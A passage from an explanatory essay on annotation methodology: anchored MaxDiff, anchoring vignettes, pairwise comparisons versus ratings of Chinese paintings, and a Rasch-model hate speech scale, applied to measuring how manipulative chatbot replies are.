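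Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tested this. A first group of 111 people judged 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. Orme then gave the 12 most important features to some new participants and the 12 least important to others, so none of them compared features across the two lists. Ordinary best-worst scores couldn't have shown which list was more important. With the follow-up question, all 12 features on the first list scored above all 12 on the second. People answered "all" for 44% of the sets from the first list and 16% of those from the second. The question added about three seconds per set.

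The new scores explained 94% to 95% of the variation in the original ones, although part of that reflects the large difference between the two lists. The problem with units also appeared in the experiment, where the gaps between the unimportant features were smaller. Orme, whose company sells software for such surveys, attributes this to noisier answers about those features. Orme calls the scores "anchored" rather than "absolute" for this reason, and because people's standards of importance may differ. The follow-up question brings back these differences in strictness, which comparisons had removed.

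Leaving "some" answers out of the analysis can badly distort the results. In Lattery's survey, they made up 72% of the answers. Of the 163 people, 77 answered "all" for certain sets and "some" for the rest, so they clearly thought that some features fell below the cut-off. An analysis that ignored the "some" answers put every feature above the cut-off for all 77. When Lattery coded those answers as described, the scores agreed with people's answers on whether the features were all above the cut-off, all below it or mixed for 162 of the 163 people, up from 50.

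### Anchoring vignettes

Anchors can also correct ratings. King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes for surveys in which people from different countries use the same scale differently. Participants rated how much say they had in government, then used the same scale to rate five fictional people described in short stories. One of these people is a man without clean drinking water who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". Everyone reads the same stories, so differences in their ratings of the fictional people reflect differences in how they use the scale.

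The simplest correction records where a person's rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes. In the earlier example, the strict annotator rated B, C and D as 2, 3 and 4, and the lenient one rated them 4, 5 and 6. If B and D serve as vignettes, both annotators place C between them, so the correction removes their two-point disagreement about C.

King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw ratings, the Chinese participants reported more say in government than the Mexican participants, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party. The correction reversed this order. About 40% of the Chinese participants had rated their own say below that of the man who suffers in silence.

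The method assumes that people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to the thing being measured, and that, apart from random error, they all perceive each vignette as showing the same level. The second assumption is doubtful for manipulation. An annotator who cares about secrecy and one who cares about harshness will disagree about how manipulative the vignettes are, and no adjustment of their scales can fix that.

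King and colleagues found that asking people to pick the vignette closest to their own situation worked less well, partly because people struggled to keep all the stories in mind. A scale that describes a sample reply at every point could have the same problem. Vignettes add work, but a statistical version of the method needs only some of the participants to rate them.

### Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

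Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, combined both kinds of judgment in a dataset called PPAINT. It contains 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists in each category rated its paintings from 1 to 5 for brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the same specialists compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five qualities, with ties allowed. The two rounds produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

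| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W between the experts' rankings | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Split-half correlation between groups of experts | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Fleiss's kappa, with ratings converted to pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

Comparisons had a higher W than ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. But W favors comparisons, because each expert's ranking from comparisons used about 24 judgments per painting, while the ranking from ratings used only one. A five-point scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings tied. Comparisons also had higher kappas, which are a fairer test because they measure agreement on individual pairs. Practice could explain some of that lead, because the experts rated every painting before they compared any.

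The ratings look much better once time is taken into account. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 when the rankings came from comparisons and 0.62 when they came from ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, about nine experts giving ratings would match the reliability of five making comparisons. At the speeds in this study, the nine experts giving ratings would need about 4 hours per category, and the five making comparisons would need about 36. Zhao and colleagues could have saved some of that time by comparing fewer pairs, but probably not enough to close the gap.

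The ratings then supplied the scale. For each category and quality, the researchers looked for two paintings rated about 2, two rated about 3 and two rated about 4, choosing those on which the experts disagreed least. These became the anchors. The researchers computed Elo ratings from the comparisons, pulled the anchors back toward their target values after each pass through the data, and converted the results with

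score = 1 + 4 × s(a × Elo rating + b)

The curve keeps every score between 1 and 5, and the anchors determine a and b. As a check, the researchers repeated the process with an anchored version of Davidson's model for ties.

The anchors changed the scale much more than the order. Without them, the two methods ranked the paintings almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.999), but their scores differed by 0.28 points on average. With them, the rank correlation was 0.995 and the average difference fell to 0.16 points. The closer match doesn't prove that the scale is right, because both methods used the same anchors.

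Zhao and colleagues also used a fixed set of references to label new paintings. A vision-language model compared every pair in a pool of 50 paintings, and the researchers froze the resulting scores. Each new painting needed ten comparisons with members of the pool. Labeling 3,000 paintings took 30,725 comparisons, while comparing every pair would have taken about 4.5 million. A company could label each month's chatbot replies this way and keep them on one scale.

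The same principle applies to chatbot replies, since comparisons leave the scale undefined for any construct and anchors can define it. But comparisons may not improve agreement by the same amount. These experts shared training and detailed scoring rules, and they could take in two paintings at a glance, while two long conversations take much more effort to compare. Still, comparisons helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, and least with color, which suggests they may also help with vague constructs.

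Finding anchors would probably be harder for manipulation than for paintings. The method needs items whose absolute level people agree on, and even for paintings some groups had only three suitable anchors instead of six. Annotators may agree on how manipulative "Good night" and blackmail are, but not on "I'll be lonely without you". Anchors at the two extremes would fix the scale's zero and unit, but the cut-off probably lies in the middle, where annotators disagree.

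### A hate speech scale built from ratings

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, built a continuous scale without any comparisons. They had 11,143 crowd workers answer ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. The questions ranged in severity from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it dehumanized a group or called for genocide.

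They analyzed the answers with a Rasch model, which belongs to the same family as the ordered-response model for Likert ratings. It predicts how likely an annotator is to choose one answer instead of the next milder one:

log-odds = comment's score − question's difficulty − annotator's severity − difficulty of that step

Suppose a comment scores 1 and both difficulties are 0. An annotator with a severity of 1 chooses the harsher of the two answers 50% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 chooses it 88% of the time. In the model, this difference comes from the annotators, not the comment. Equal differences in score correspond to equal changes in log-odds anywhere on the scale, which is why Kennedy and colleagues call it an interval scale.

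Such a model needs overlap between annotators, so each worker labeled 20 new comments and 6 from a shared reference set chosen to cover the whole range. At least four people labeled each new comment. The reliability of the comment scores was 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels.

With ten questions, a comment's score can show where it stands relative to insult, dehumanization or a call for violence, which a single question couldn't do. Kennedy and colleagues propose cut-offs between such levels, though the scale's zero is still a convention. For emotional pressure, a researcher might ask whether a reply urges the user to stay, blames the user for leaving, or threatens a consequence.

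A cut-off yields a percentage for the population only if the sample represents that population or the researcher can correct for how it differs. Kennedy and colleagues oversampled comments that seemed likely to be hateful or supportive, but they gave every comment some chance of selection, so weighting can undo the imbalance. Suppose a screening program flags 2,000 of 100,000 chatbot replies, and annotators label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. They find 200 manipulative replies among the flagged and 5 among the unflagged, which is 20.5% of the sample. But each flagged reply in the sample represents 4 replies in the full set, and each unflagged one represents 196, so the estimated total is 800 + 980 = 1,780 manipulative replies, or 1.8%. This estimate is quite uncertain because more than half of it comes from the five unflagged replies.

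This is the best evidence that a good rating model can do much of what comparisons do, since the model removes differences in annotators' strictness and also locates cut-offs. It doesn't show that ratings order comments better than comparisons would, because nobody compared the comments in pairs. The workers took a median of 49 minutes to label 26 comments, nearly two minutes each. The model gives each annotator a single severity, so it can't represent someone who is strict about harshness but lenient about secrecy.

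*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the same scale to test nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine flagged hateful features more readily than the median human annotator. A scale built from the models' ratings alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models required much stronger evidence than people did before they agreed that a comment was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. A cut-off set on human ratings would therefore not mean the same thing on the models' scale, despite the similar order.

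### When absolute judgments shift too

All these repairs rely on absolute judgments, which depend on context. People's standards drift as the mix of replies changes, and context also affects answers to the yes-or-no question. Lattery found that people called fewer features very important when they ticked them in lists of ten than when they answered about four at a time. Their answers also changed when the survey covered 12 features instead of 20, especially with the lists. Models' judgments also depend on context. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly stricter.

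Anchors correct for any shift that affects them and the new replies equally. In the earlier example of drift, only 6% of the improved chatbot's replies were above the original line, but annotators flagged 35%. Suppose the developer had kept a reply from the old batch that was exactly on the line and asked annotators whether each new reply was more intense than it. Annotators who could order the replies correctly would have picked 6% of the new ones, however far their own standards had moved.

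A shift that varies along the scale is harder to correct. The models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study applied the general hate speech label more readily than their overall strictness would predict, and answered yes to the questions about violence and genocide less readily. An anchor at one level would not have corrected the error at the other, so a scale needs anchors throughout its range, particularly near the cut-off. Anchors also can't place a tactic that resembles none of them. For example, a set of guilt trips is little help in rating a chatbot that hides a fee.

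The anchor on the line also preserves the standard of the people who put it there. They judged it among the old chatbot's replies, and they might have drawn the line elsewhere if they had seen a different batch. Freezing the anchor makes this year's percentage comparable with last year's, but it can't show that the original line was in the right place.
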